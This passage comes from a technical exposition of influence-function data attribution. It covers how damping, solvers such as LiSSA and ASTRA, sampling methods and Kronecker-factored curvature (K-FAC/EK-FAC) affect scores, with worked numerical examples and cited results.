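Damping thus gives a flat direction more weight than any other, while the pseudo-inverse ignores it. When G is computed on the full training set, this difference does not affect the scores for exactly flat directions. A small step along such a direction changes none of the model's predictions on the training data, so no training gradient has a component along it. The difference does matter for nearly flat directions, and also when the matrix is computed from a sample of the data, because the gradients of examples outside the sample can have large components along directions that are flat only for the sample.

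With G, any positive λ makes the matrix invertible. With the true Hessian, λ must be larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) explains. Too little damping can do harm. For example, the Hessian of the two-weight network with a target of 0 has eigenvalues 3 and −1. Damping of 0.9 turns the −1 into −0.1, so the inverse multiplies that direction by −10 instead of −1.

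Damping can also reorder the training examples. Suppose the earlier two-parameter Hessian diag(100, 1) is used with query gradient (1, 1) and training gradients A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 2). The damped scores are 10/(100 + λ) for A and 2/(1 + λ) for B, so A ranks above B once λ exceeds 23.75.

| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.000 | B |
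| 1 | 0.099 | 1.000 | B |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.182 | B |
| 23.75 | 0.081 | 0.081 | Tie |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.020 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0020 | A |

When λ exceeds 23.75, A ranks first, as it does under the gradient dot product. As λ grows further, the ratio of A's score to B's approaches 5, the ratio of their dot products. A pseudo-inverse with a threshold between 1 and 100 would also rank A first, but it would do so by discarding the second direction, which would give B a score of zero.

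Damping therefore determines how much the score uses the curvature. The weight is close to 1/σ where σ is much larger than λ, and close to 1/λ where σ is much smaller, so the score weights all directions of the second kind about equally, as the dot product does. If λ exceeds most of G's eigenvalues, a careful approximation of G may add little. Stopping an iterative solver early has a similar effect, which the next section explains. A comparison with the plain dot product shows how much the curvature contributes, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) makes this comparison for scores that weight training data.

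### What a damped score estimates

Damping changes what an influence score estimates. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) identifies the new target and names it the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF), which gives the parameters that minimise a modified training objective.

The first modification is a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖², on moving away from the parameters θₛ at which training stopped. The Hessian of this penalty is λI, the same matrix that damping adds.

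The second modification deals with training that stopped before reaching a minimum. Minimising the original loss from θₛ would then move the parameters even if nobody removed an example. Bae and colleagues therefore replace each example's loss with a *Bregman divergence*:

D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − ∇L(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

Here yₛ is the model's output at θₛ, y is its output at the new parameters, and L is the loss as a function of the output. The divergence D is the height of the loss at y above its tangent plane at yₛ. It is zero when the output has not changed, and it is never negative if L is convex. For half the squared error, D is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The label cancels out in both cases, so the model is in effect training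 on its own predictions.

To remove example z, one then minimises

average of D over the training set + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² − ε L(z, θ), with ε = 1/n.

The last term decreases as the loss on z increases, while the others penalize moving the parameters and the training predictions away from their current values. At ε = 0 the minimum is θₛ, even if training stopped early, so the derivation in the first section applies. The Hessian of the objective at θₛ is G + λI, since the residual R vanishes when D has zero slope at yₛ. As ε increases from 0, the parameters therefore initially move at the rate (G + λI)⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the loss on z. The damped Gauss-Newton score gives the effect of this movement exactly to first order.

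Unlike the PBRF, leave-one-out retraining starts from fresh parameters instead of θₛ, has no penalty on distance, and fits the actual labels. Bae and colleagues call the resulting differences the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps. The score differs from the PBRF because of two errors, one from the first-order approximation and one from an inexact solver for the inverse-curvature product. In networks ranging from small classifiers to a two-layer transformer, the three gaps were larger than the two errors. For the transformer, which they trained for only ten epochs (passes over the data), the non-convergence gap was the largest.

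They also removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from a tenth of the MNIST handwritten digits and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of ground truth. These are the Spearman rank correlations:

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from θₛ | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
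| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, many of the correlations with retraining are indistinguishable from zero. Agreement with the PBRF is much stronger, but damping makes it easier to achieve. Bae and colleagues found that a larger λ reduces both the linearization error and the solver error. It keeps the parameters closer to θₛ, where the first-order approximation is more accurate, and lets a solver compute the inverse-curvature product accurately in fewer iterations. But it also widens the proximity gap. With enough damping, a score could match the PBRF almost perfectly and still be of very little use for predicting the results of retraining. Agreement with the PBRF is therefore good evidence that a method has computed the damped score accurately, but weaker evidence that the score is useful.

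### Predicting a distribution of retrained models

In their work on distributional attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues still compare predictions with retraining, but they blame its randomness for much of the poor agreement. On a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, individual leave-one-out runs had almost no correlation with the predictions. When they averaged over hundreds of random seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The predictions came from *unrolled differentiation*, which follows an example's effect through every training step, so this result is not direct evidence that influence functions are accurate.

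One approach treats the trained model as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the data. An attribution method should then predict how removing an example changes the distribution, including its spread. The proposed method shifts each of several trained models by its own influence estimate, which gives approximate samples of the models that retraining without the example would produce.

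The justification comes from the training dynamics. Let r be the effect on the parameters of removing an example, up to the factor 1/n. Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes r, along a direction with curvature σ, to approximately

(1 − ησ) r + ηg,

where g is now the example's gradient along that direction. If σ is positive and the learning rate is small enough, r settles at g/σ, which is the influence formula. If σ is zero, the first term no longer shrinks r. It then grows without limit unless g is also zero, in which case r keeps whatever value it picked up earlier in training. The final model contains no record of that value.

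Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, unrolled differentiation converges to the Hessian's pseudo-inverse times the gradient, plus an undetermined component along flat directions. Using the pseudo-inverse alone keeps the part that the final model determines and drops the undetermined component. In the concrete-strength network, the query gradient had only a tiny component along flat directions, so dropping the undetermined component lost little.

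A second theorem gives the same formula without tracking the training steps. It assumes that the probability of parameters falls exponentially with their loss, and takes the limit in which all the probability lies on the minima. For small changes in an example's weight, shifting each model by the pseudo-inverse response gives the closest match to the new distribution. The result requires the example's loss to be the same at every minimum.

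These results assume much less than convexity, but both theorems still require the nonzero eigenvalues to be bounded away from zero. That is hard to reconcile with measured spectra, in which many eigenvalues are tiny. In experiments on the spread of retrained outputs, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well.

The first theorem also describes training that continues indefinitely. After T steps at a constant learning rate η, the recursion gives a direction with eigenvalue σ the weight (1 − (1 − ησ)ᵀ)/σ, where the superscript T is a power. With η = 0.01 and T = 10,000, the weights for eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.0001 are 0.01, 1 and 99.5, and the weight tends to 100 as the eigenvalue goes to zero. Damping of 0.01, which equals 1/(ηT), gives almost the same weights in the first table. The match is rougher at intermediate eigenvalues.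 At 0.01, for example, the recursion gives 63 and damping gives 50. For a run that ended before its slowest directions settled, damping is therefore a better description than the pseudo-inverse, which describes the limit of endless training.

### Low-curvature directions carry signal

If small eigenvalues mostly amplified noise, discarding their directions should improve the scores. Wang and colleagues tested this with small networks trained on 6,144 images each from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They used EK-FAC to estimate the principal directions of G and formed five nested groups, from only those with eigenvalues above 0.1 to all those above 0.00001. They then computed inverse-curvature products with ASTRA, their iterative solver, and measured the LDS for each group, keeping only the part of the products within that group's directions.

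Restricting the scores to high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. As the solver ran, the high-curvature part converged first, and the LDS kept rising while the low-curvature part improved. A pseudo-inverse with a high threshold would have lost much of this accuracy.

The experiment does not isolate the value of low curvature from the value of keeping more of the gradient, because the wider groups contain many more directions as well as flatter ones. Wang and colleagues also set the damping to 0.0001 to make the effect visible, but used 0.0052 in their main experiments on the same datasets. At the larger value, directions with eigenvalues well below 0.005 all have nearly equal weight, so keeping them matters more than knowing their exact curvature.

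### A gradient covariance from 32 examples

An estimate from too few examples can miss almost all of the curvature. Yao and colleagues computed a gradient covariance from 32 examples for a part of their model with about 600 million parameters. Each example contributes one outer product ggᵀ, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the sum of all 32 has a *rank* of at most 32, meaning at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues. In every other direction the estimated curvature is zero, so the damped inverse just multiplies by 1/λ.

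Writing vᵢ for the 32 principal directions, of unit length, and σᵢ for their eigenvalues, the inverse is

(C + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) [I − Σᵢ (σᵢ/(σᵢ + λ)) vᵢvᵢᵀ].

Apart from the factor 1/λ, this is the identity with corrections in 32 directions. Those corrections can still matter if most gradients lie close to the same few directions, but the 32 gradients here were almost perpendicular to each other, with an average pairwise cosine of −0.002. Doubling the number of examples increased the captured share of the gradient by a factor of only about 1.3.

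Multiplying the query gradient by the inverse rotated it by about nine degrees (a cosine of 0.987), so the score was close to a rescaled gradient dot product.

Standard checks did not reveal the problem. The solver's relative error was about one in a million, and when Yao and colleagues repeated the estimate with separate sets of examples, the influence rankings had a correlation of 0.993. The rankings agreed because the curvature hardly affected them. Both were nearly the same as the dot-product ranking, which does not depend on the 32 examples used to estimate the curvature. Their agreement therefore does not show that 32 examples were enough to measure it.

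Yao and colleagues switched to EK-FAC, whose layer-by-layer structure avoids this rank limit. Their comparison explains why the small covariance was uninformative, but they did not retrain models to test which matrix gave more accurate scores. If a covariance is built from a separate outer product for each token, its rank can be as high as the number of tokens, although tokens from one document may add few new directions.

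### Choosing the damping

The most direct way to choose the damping strength λ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS). Computing the LDS requires retraining many models, which influence estimation is meant to avoid. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) found that the LDS often rises to a single peak and then falls as λ increases. The paper proposes a substitute measure for choosing λ without retraining, which worked well across several attribution methods.

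Wang and colleagues derive λ from the length of training. They divide the run into three segments, compute 1/(learning rate × steps) for each, and take a weighted average. For FashionMNIST, λ was 0.0052 after 20 epochs. For a version with some random labels, trained for three epochs at a third of the learning rate, λ was 0.10. The learning rate times the number of epochs was twenty times smaller in this second run, and λ was about twenty times larger. For GPT-2, fine-tuned for three epochs, λ was 0.011. They obtained their LDS results without tuning λ against retrained models, which shows that the rule can work but not that it finds the best value.

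λ can also be set to the *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters that many training runs include. If the penalty is (w/2)‖θ‖², its second derivatives are wI, so damping of w is part of the true Hessian of the training objective. Mlodozeniec and colleagues add this amount and then apply a pseudo-inverse that discards eigenvalues below 0.0001 times the largest, layer by layer for EK-FAC. The two steps can conflict. Their MNIST network had weight decay of 0.001, which raises the eigenvalue of every flat direction to 0.001. The threshold removes those directions only if the largest eigenvalue in the layer exceeds 10. Otherwise, the method keeps them, and the inverse multiplies the components along them by 1,000.

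How much the choice of damping λ matters depends on the method. In tests on diffusion models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that any sufficiently small λ worked reasonably well with K-FAC. TRAK and its variant D-TRAK often failed completely when λ was too small, and lost accuracy when λ was not tuned to the task. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied λ from 0.005 to 0.1 with EK-FAC on small image classifiers. Two of its four scores hardly changed, and the other two were somewhat less stable. That range covers only a factor of 20, and its lowest value is 50 times the damping in the low-curvature experiment.

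## Computing the inverse product without storing the matrix

An influence score requires the vector M⁻¹q, where q is the query gradient and M is the damped curvature matrix, either H + λI or G + λI. Iterative solvers find this vector by repeatedly multiplying trial vectors by M, which software can do without building M. A solver therefore stores only a few vectors, each with one entry per parameter. But it may need hundreds or thousands of multiplications, and it has to start again for every query.

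### Multiplying a vector by the Hessian

The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v. To compute it exactly, software takes the gradient of the loss, forms its dot product with v, and differentiates the result while holding v fixed:

Hv = ∇(vᵀ∇J).

The quantity in brackets is a single number, so the second differentiation takes only a small multiple of the computation needed for the first. In the two-weight network from earlier, with a target of 0, the loss is ½(w₁w₂)² and its gradient is (w₁w₂², w₁²w₂). For v = (1, 0), the dot product is w₁w₂². Its gradient is (w₂², 2w₁w₂), which equals (1, 2) when both weights are 1. This is the first column of H, obtained without computing the second.

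Koh and Liang took this method from a 1994 paper by Barak Pearlmutter. An alternative is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and subtract:

Hv ≈ [∇J(θ + εv) − ∇J(θ − εv)] / 2ε.

In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) used this formula on language models with up to 120 billion parameters. Each product takes two gradient passes plus vector arithmetic that takes little compute, and it works with existing software for splitting large models across GPUs. If the step ε is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference. In a model with 160 million parameters, the expected outlying eigenvalues appeared when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001, but not at 0.00001 or 0.01.

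For a 32-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, one product took about 9 seconds in one test and 22 in another. A solver that needed a thousand products would therefore take roughly three to six hours per query. Granziol and Juarev used ten products to estimate the eigenvalue distribution of the largest model, but did not compute influence scores. They found very large negative eigenvalues, which are a practical reason to solve with G instead of H.

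Multiplying a vector v by G is about as easy. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, do it with three forward passes, which compute the model's outputs, and one backward pass, which computes a gradient. Two of the forward passes, at θ + δv and θ − δv, give Dv, the rate at which the outputs change along v. The third gives the probabilities p, which determine the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. The backward pass then multiplies ADv by Dᵀ to give DᵀADv.

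### Conjugate gradients

The vector M⁻¹q minimises the function ½xᵀMx − qᵀx, because its gradient, Mx − q, is zero there. A solver can therefore start from a guess and adjust it to reduce the function's value.

*Conjugate gradients* picks its directions so that a step along one never undoes progress along another. This holds for two directions u and v when uᵀMv = 0. In exact arithmetic, the method reaches the exact answer in at most p steps for p parameters, and it often gets close much sooner. For M = diag(100, 1) and q = (1, 1), it moves from zero to (0.0198, 0.0198) and then to the exact answer, (0.01, 1).

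The conjugacy condition is defined for one fixed matrix. If every step estimates M from a new minibatch, directions that were conjugate for the last batch are generally not conjugate for the next, and the method loses its advantage. Wang and colleagues note that attribution researchers usually prefer other solvers for this reason. Koh and Liang avoided the noise by using all 55,000 training images at each iteration, but for a language model that would mean a pass over the whole corpus per iteration. Reusing a single sample of the data also keeps the matrix fixed, but Yao and colleagues found that a small sample can miss almost all of the curvature.

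### The Neumann series and LiSSA

A *Neumann series* is a geometric series for matrices. For a number m between 0 and 2, 1/m = 1 + (1 − m) + (1 − m)² + …. Replacing m with aM, where a is a small positive step size, gives

M⁻¹q = a[q + (I − aM)q + (I − aM)²q + …].

Software adds up the terms with a simple update, starting from x₀ = 0:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + a(q − Mxₖ).

This is gradient descent on the function that conjugate gradients minimises. Along a direction where M has eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − as, so the series converges only if a is below 2/s for every eigenvalue s. Wang and colleagues use the stricter condition a < 1/(σₘₐₓ + λ), where σₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of G. This keeps 1 − as between 0 and 1.

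The sharpest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others. In the diag(100, 1) example, even with a step size of 0.01, it takes 459 steps to bring the second component within 1% of its true value, whereas conjugate gradients needed two steps in total.

The Neumann update tolerates noise. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan introduced *LiSSA* (linear-time stochastic second-order algorithm) in 2017. In attribution research, LiSSA estimates M from a random minibatch at each step and averages the results of several runs. *HyperINF* (2024) credits Agarwal et al. with proving that the recursion converges when no eigenvalue exceeds 1, which can be ensured by rescaling the loss. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) proves that a single run is identical to stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic function.

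Koh and Liang used ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step, on their logistic regression model of the ten digits. The runs took 50,000 Hessian-vector products in total, fewer than there were training images, and the influence scores still matched the results of retraining. Even a single run identified the most influential examples.

LiSSA is harder to use on deep networks, where it has a reputation for instability. Klochkov and Liu trace much of this instability to the choice of step size, batch size and number of steps. A step size that is safe for the average matrix can be unsafe for a minibatch. Suppose one example in a hundred has curvature 100 along some direction and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so a step size of 0.5 should halve the error along that direction at each step. But with a batch size of one, drawing the rare example multiplies the error by 1 −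 0.5 × 100 = −49.

They show that, under certain conditions on the gradients, the batch size should be at least about twice the sum of G's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. Random test vectors give estimates of both quantities. With damping of 5, their recommendations include:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Smallest batch | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
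| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

One ordinary text sequence per step is therefore enough for the language models. Klochkov and Liu's code runs on 7-billion-parameter models with four GPUs. On ResNet-18, batches of 10 converged more slowly than batches of 100, even when averaged over ten runs to use the same total amount of data.

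The number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping λ, so damping of 0.05 would require about 100,000 steps for Llama-1. Damping of 5 is very strong for this model. Its average eigenvalue is 0.0000057, so the eigenvalues add up to about 40,000, and at most 8,000 of its 7 billion directions can have curvature above 5. In almost all the other directions, the score behaves much like a dot product of gradients.

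Suppressing a few thousand directions can still matter. Klochkov and Liu used gradients from the OPT model to compare ten factual sentences and their paraphrases. Multiplying the gradients by the inverse generally made unrelated sentences look less similar, so the true pairs stood out more. They interpret this to mean that the sharpest directions encode general features of language and the flatter ones more specific content. Twenty sentences are weak evidence for this interpretation, and the test involved no retraining.

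### Stopping early adds damping

Stopping a slow solver early changes the score in a predictable way, because the solution has not yet converged in the low-curvature directions.

After J Neumann steps from zero, a direction where M has eigenvalue s has received the weight

a[1 + (1 − as) + … + (1 − as)ᴶ⁻¹] = (1 − (1 − as)ᴶ)/s,

which is the earlier formula for a training run that ended too soon, with a as the learning rate and J as the number of training steps. The weight is close to 1/s for large s and to aJ for very small s, so stopping after J steps acts roughly like adding 1/(aJ) to the damping.

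With a = 0.005 and J = 100, this implicit damping is 2:

| Eigenvalue of M | Correct weight, 1/s | Weight after 100 steps | Weight with damping of 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0994 | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.394 | 0.333 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.499 | 0.498 |

The approximation is good at both ends and about 15% off in the middle. But at an eigenvalue of 0.01, both weights are 200 times too small.

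Stopping early can change which training example ranks first. In the earlier example with training gradients A = (10, 0) and B = (0, 2), B ranks first by the exact score and A ranks first by the gradient dot product. With a = 0.005, A stays ahead for the first ten steps and B overtakes it at the eleventh. An analyst who stopped at step ten would have computed ten curvature products and obtained the same ranking as the dot product.

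*Arnoldi iteration* repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the matrix, each time removing the part that overlaps with earlier vectors. After m multiplications, a small m-by-m matrix describes how the large matrix acts on the directions found so far, and its extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the large one. Schioppa and colleagues applied this method to influence functions in 2022, keeping only the leading eigenvectors. These depend on the model and not on the query, so an analyst can reuse them for new queries. But 100 eigenvectors of a 7-billion-parameter model would take 2.8 terabytes of storage, and the method entirely discards the flatter directions that helped predict retraining in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

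### ASTRA

Wang and colleagues designed ASTRA to make those directions converge sooner. Plain Neumann steps are slow because one step size has to serve every direction. ASTRA in effect gives each direction its own, by multiplying each correction by the inverse of P, the EK-FAC approximation to G:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + a(P + λI)⁻¹(q − (Gₖ + λI)xₖ),

where Gₖ is a minibatch estimate of G. Numerical analysts call this *preconditioning*.

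If x starts at zero and a is 1, the first step gives (P + λI)⁻¹q, the product that EK-FAC would use for its influence score. EK-FAC alone has a bias that extra computation does not remove. The solver's later steps adjust the first result using products with G itself. The average correction is zero only when (G + λI)x = q, so errors in P can slow the solver down or force a smaller step size, but they do not change the solution it approaches.

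Suppose the true matrix is diag(100, 1), without damping, and P is diag(50, 2). For q = (1, 1), EK-FAC gives (0.02, 0.5), while the correct answer is (0.01, 1). Starting from the EK-FAC answer with a = 0.5, ASTRA corrects the first component in one step and brings the second within 1% of its correct value in 14 steps, compared with 459 for the plain Neumann series.

One source of bias is that EK-FAC ignores the matrix entries that link different layers. Granziol and Juarev tested the effect of this omission by multiplying random vectors by the Hessian H of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with and without those entries. Leaving them out caused an average error 94% as large as the full product. However, some of the links between layers in H come from the residual R, which G omits anyway.

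To find out whether a more accurate product gives better scores, Wang and colleagues retrained models on 100 random halves of each training set:

| Data | Model | Training examples | Training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete strength (tabular) | Multilayer perceptron | 896 | 10,000 |
| Parkinson's disease (tabular) | Multilayer perceptron | 5,280 | 10,000 |
| MNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 5,000 |
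| FashionMNIST | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% random labels | Multilayer perceptron | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 (convolutional) | 3,072 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 4,656 sequences | 1,000 |

EK-FAC and ASTRA used the same damping, so the comparison isolates the accuracy of the inverse-curvature product. ASTRA, which produced the LDS of around 0.5 quoted earlier, beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was on the convolutional network, where EK-FAC makes additional simplifying assumptions. On that network, ASTRA reached an LDS of 0.6 after averaging scores over several trained models, against 0.25 for EK-FAC. If the 0.25 comes from a single model, averaging explains part of the gap.

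On FashionMNIST, computing the inverse product more accurately helped much more when Wang and colleagues averaged over several models. For a single model, the main obstacle was probably the randomness of training, which no solver can remove.

ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. In all four settings where it was compared with the plain Neumann series, its best step size among those tried was 0.01. The plain series made slower progress, and its best step size ranged from 0.01 to 1 across those settings.

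The LDS results may not come from fully converged solutions, though. On MNIST, ASTRA took 200 steps with a step size that started at 0.00052 and halved every 50 steps. It also used momentum, which made each step about ten times as effective. With these settings, ASTRA would remove nearly all of the error along a direction where EK-FAC's damped curvature is a tenth of the true value, but only about a fifth of the error where it is twice the true value. Much of the gain on MNIST therefore probably came from directions whose curvature EK-FAC underestimates.

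### Sampling instead of solving

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid solving for M⁻¹q at all. They draw many sets of parameters w near the trained parameters θ₀, with probability proportional to

exp(−sum of the training losses at w − (γ/2)‖w − θ₀‖²).

They then record the losses of the training example and the query at every draw. With the sign used here, the influence score is the covariance of the two losses. If the losses tend to rise and fall together as the parameters vary, the training example is helpful.

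A short calculation shows where the inverse comes from. Near a minimum, the sum of the losses is roughly quadratic with Hessian nH, so the draws follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance (nH + γI)⁻¹. They spread widely along flat directions and hardly at all along sharp ones. For small moves, the two losses change by the dot products of the move with g and q. The covariance of those changes is

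qᵀ(nH + γI)⁻¹g = (1/n) qᵀ(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹g,

which is the damped influence formula, including the factor 1/n. The actual covariance also contains higher-order effects that the formula ignores.

Kreer and colleagues generate the draws by taking noisy gradient steps, with a spring-like force pulling the parameters back towards θ₀. At each draw they run the model on all the candidate training examples and queries, but they need no curvature products or matrix factorisation. One set of draws gives the scores for every pair of example and query, and for every pair of tokens.

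On a ResNet-9 with 2 million parameters, the sampling method's LDS was close to EK-FAC's, but EK-FAC ran about five times faster. In a speed test on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the sampling method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. That test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, too few for EK-FAC to make up the time it spends on its factorisation, and no models were retrained to check accuracy.

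The evidence so far on sampling's accuracy in language models is unfavourable. On a fine-tuned model with 14 million parameters, sampling reached an LDS of 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the gradient dot product, even after a wide search over the sampler's settings. Kreer and colleagues blame poor sampling and expect better samplers to close the gap. In their 2026 conference slides, they list about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens as the method's current limits, and choosing its settings as an unsolved problem.

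Sampling also requires a lot of computation when searching a large corpus. The speed test used 2,000 draws, so it ran the model 2,000 times on every candidate example. A solver followed by dot products needs one gradient per candidate, which takes about as much work as three runs of the model.

### Paying again for every query

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, put a LiSSA solution at J × b × p operations for J steps, b examples per batch and p parameters. This count does not depend directly on the number of training examples, although J depends on how sharply the training loss curves. Each query needs a separate solution.

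Wang and colleagues describe ASTRA's extra steps as a relatively small part of the total computation needed to search a whole training set. That is true for a large corpus but not for their own experiments. On GPT-2, 300 steps with batches of 16 processed 4,800 sequences per query, slightly more than the whole training set. On MNIST, the solver processed more than eight times as many images as the training set contains. With a billion training sequences, processing 4,800 sequences would be negligible next to computing the billion gradients that the search must compare with the solution. As Li and colleagues point out, storing or recomputing those gradients is a separate bottleneck, which a faster solver does not relieve.

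A stored factorisation such as EK-FAC instead requires most of the computation up front and little for each query. Kreer and colleagues fitted one for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on a million text samples, and it took up 41 GiB of disk space. That was not worthwhile for 18 queries. An analyst with thousands of queries would compute the factorisation once, and each inverse-curvature product would then take only a few multiplications by modest-sized matrices in each layer.

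## Kronecker-factored curvature

*K-FAC* (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces each layer's curvature matrix with two much smaller matrices. One describes the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the eigenvectors derived from these two matrices but measures the eigenvalues separately.

Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, designed K-FAC to speed up training, building on an approximation that Tom Heskes had proposed in 2000. They wanted each training step to divide the gradient by the curvature without needing much more computation than an ordinary step. An optimiser must keep re-estimating the curvature as the parameters change, whereas an influence score needs it only at the final parameters. Inverting a matrix with thousands of rows slows a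 training loop considerably, but Grosse and colleagues point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that it hardly matters in attribution, because one inversion serves every query.

### The gradient of a linear layer

Most of a network's parameters are in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies a vector of inputs h, called *activations*, by a weight matrix W. Let d be the *output gradient*, the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs Wh. Output i includes the term Wᵢⱼhⱼ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ is dᵢhⱼ. The gradient with respect to W is therefore the outer product dhᵀ.

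K-FAC uses the fact that two vectors determine a layer's gradient on one example. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, these vectors contain 15,104 numbers in total, while the layer has 45 million weights.

A curvature matrix needs the gradient as one long vector, so software stacks the columns of dhᵀ on top of each other. The result is h ⊗ d, the *Kronecker product* of the two vectors. In general, X ⊗ Y is the matrix obtained by replacing each entry of X with that entry times the whole of Y. If X has two rows and two columns,

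X ⊗ Y = [x₁₁Y, x₁₂Y; x₂₁Y, x₂₂Y].

If X is 4,096 by 4,096 and Y is 11,008 by 11,008, their Kronecker product is about 45 million by 45 million, the same size as the curvature matrix of the layer described above.

### Discarding the links between layers

K-FAC approximates the Fisher information F, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G for a model trained with softmax and cross-entropy. The network's gradient concatenates the gradients of its layers, so F consists of blocks, one for each pair of layers. The *block-diagonal approximation* sets every block that pairs two different layers to zero. One can then invert each remaining block separately, and the influence score becomes a sum of per-layer scores.

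This step can discard a lot, as Granziol and Juarev found when they multiplied random vectors by a Hessian without the entries that link different layers. But influence scores use the inverse, and a matrix with large entries off the diagonal can have an inverse with small ones. For example, if 100 layers have one parameter each and the curvature matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else, its inverse has about 0.99 on the diagonal and −0.01 everywhere else.

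Martens and Grosse found a similar pattern in a small digit classifier with 20 units in each hidden layer. Their approximation to F had large entries between layers, but the largest entries of its inverse lay within layers or between neighbouring ones. A block-diagonal matrix approximated the inverse reasonably well but F poorly. They also developed a more accurate but more complicated version that keeps the links between neighbouring layers. Influence methods generally use the simpler block-diagonal version.

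Small entries in the inverse can still add up. In the 100-layer example, if the query gradient is 1 for every parameter, the correct inverse product is 0.0099 for every parameter. Inverting only the diagonal gives 0.5, about fifty times too large.

Hong and colleagues review theoretical reasons to expect weak links. With cross-entropy, training tends to push the entries between different units towards zero. At random initial parameters, the off-diagonal blocks also shrink relative to the diagonal ones as the number of classes grows, so the links may be weaker in language models, which have large vocabularies. These results cover networks with at most one hidden layer, so they only weakly support ignoring the links in a network with dozens of layers. Optimisers that ignore the links sometimes train better than those that keep them, but this is not evidence about influence scores, which are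 meant to estimate a specific change in the parameters.

### Replacing an average of products with a product of averages

Within a layer, the block is the average of (h ⊗ d)(h ⊗ d)ᵀ over examples and sampled labels. Multiplying out gives

block = average of (hhᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ).

This formula is exact but saves nothing, because a sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product. K-FAC saves memory by averaging the two parts separately:

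block ≈ X ⊗ Y, where X = average of hhᵀ and Y = average of ddᵀ.

X is the *activation matrix*, and Y is the *output-gradient matrix*. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses:

(X ⊗ Y)⁻¹ = X⁻¹ ⊗ Y⁻¹.

Software therefore inverts the two small matrices, X and Y, and never builds the large one. To multiply a layer's part of a query gradient by the large matrix's inverse, it arranges that part as a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes Y⁻¹VX⁻¹.

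Averaging separately is correct if the products of activations in hhᵀ are uncorrelated with the products of output gradients in ddᵀ. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions. They show that, for any pair of weights, the error depends only on statistical relationships among three or more activations and output gradients, which vanish if these quantities are jointly Gaussian. This result requires labels sampled from the model's predictions, because the output gradients for any given input then average to zero and so are uncorrelated with the activations. With the actual labels, they may be correlated unless training has reached a minimum.

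Real networks have dependences that K-FAC cannot represent. Hong and colleagues give the example of a parameter that is rarely active and also rarely receives a large gradient. K-FAC captures how often each of these happens but not whether they happen on the same examples.

### A layer with four weights

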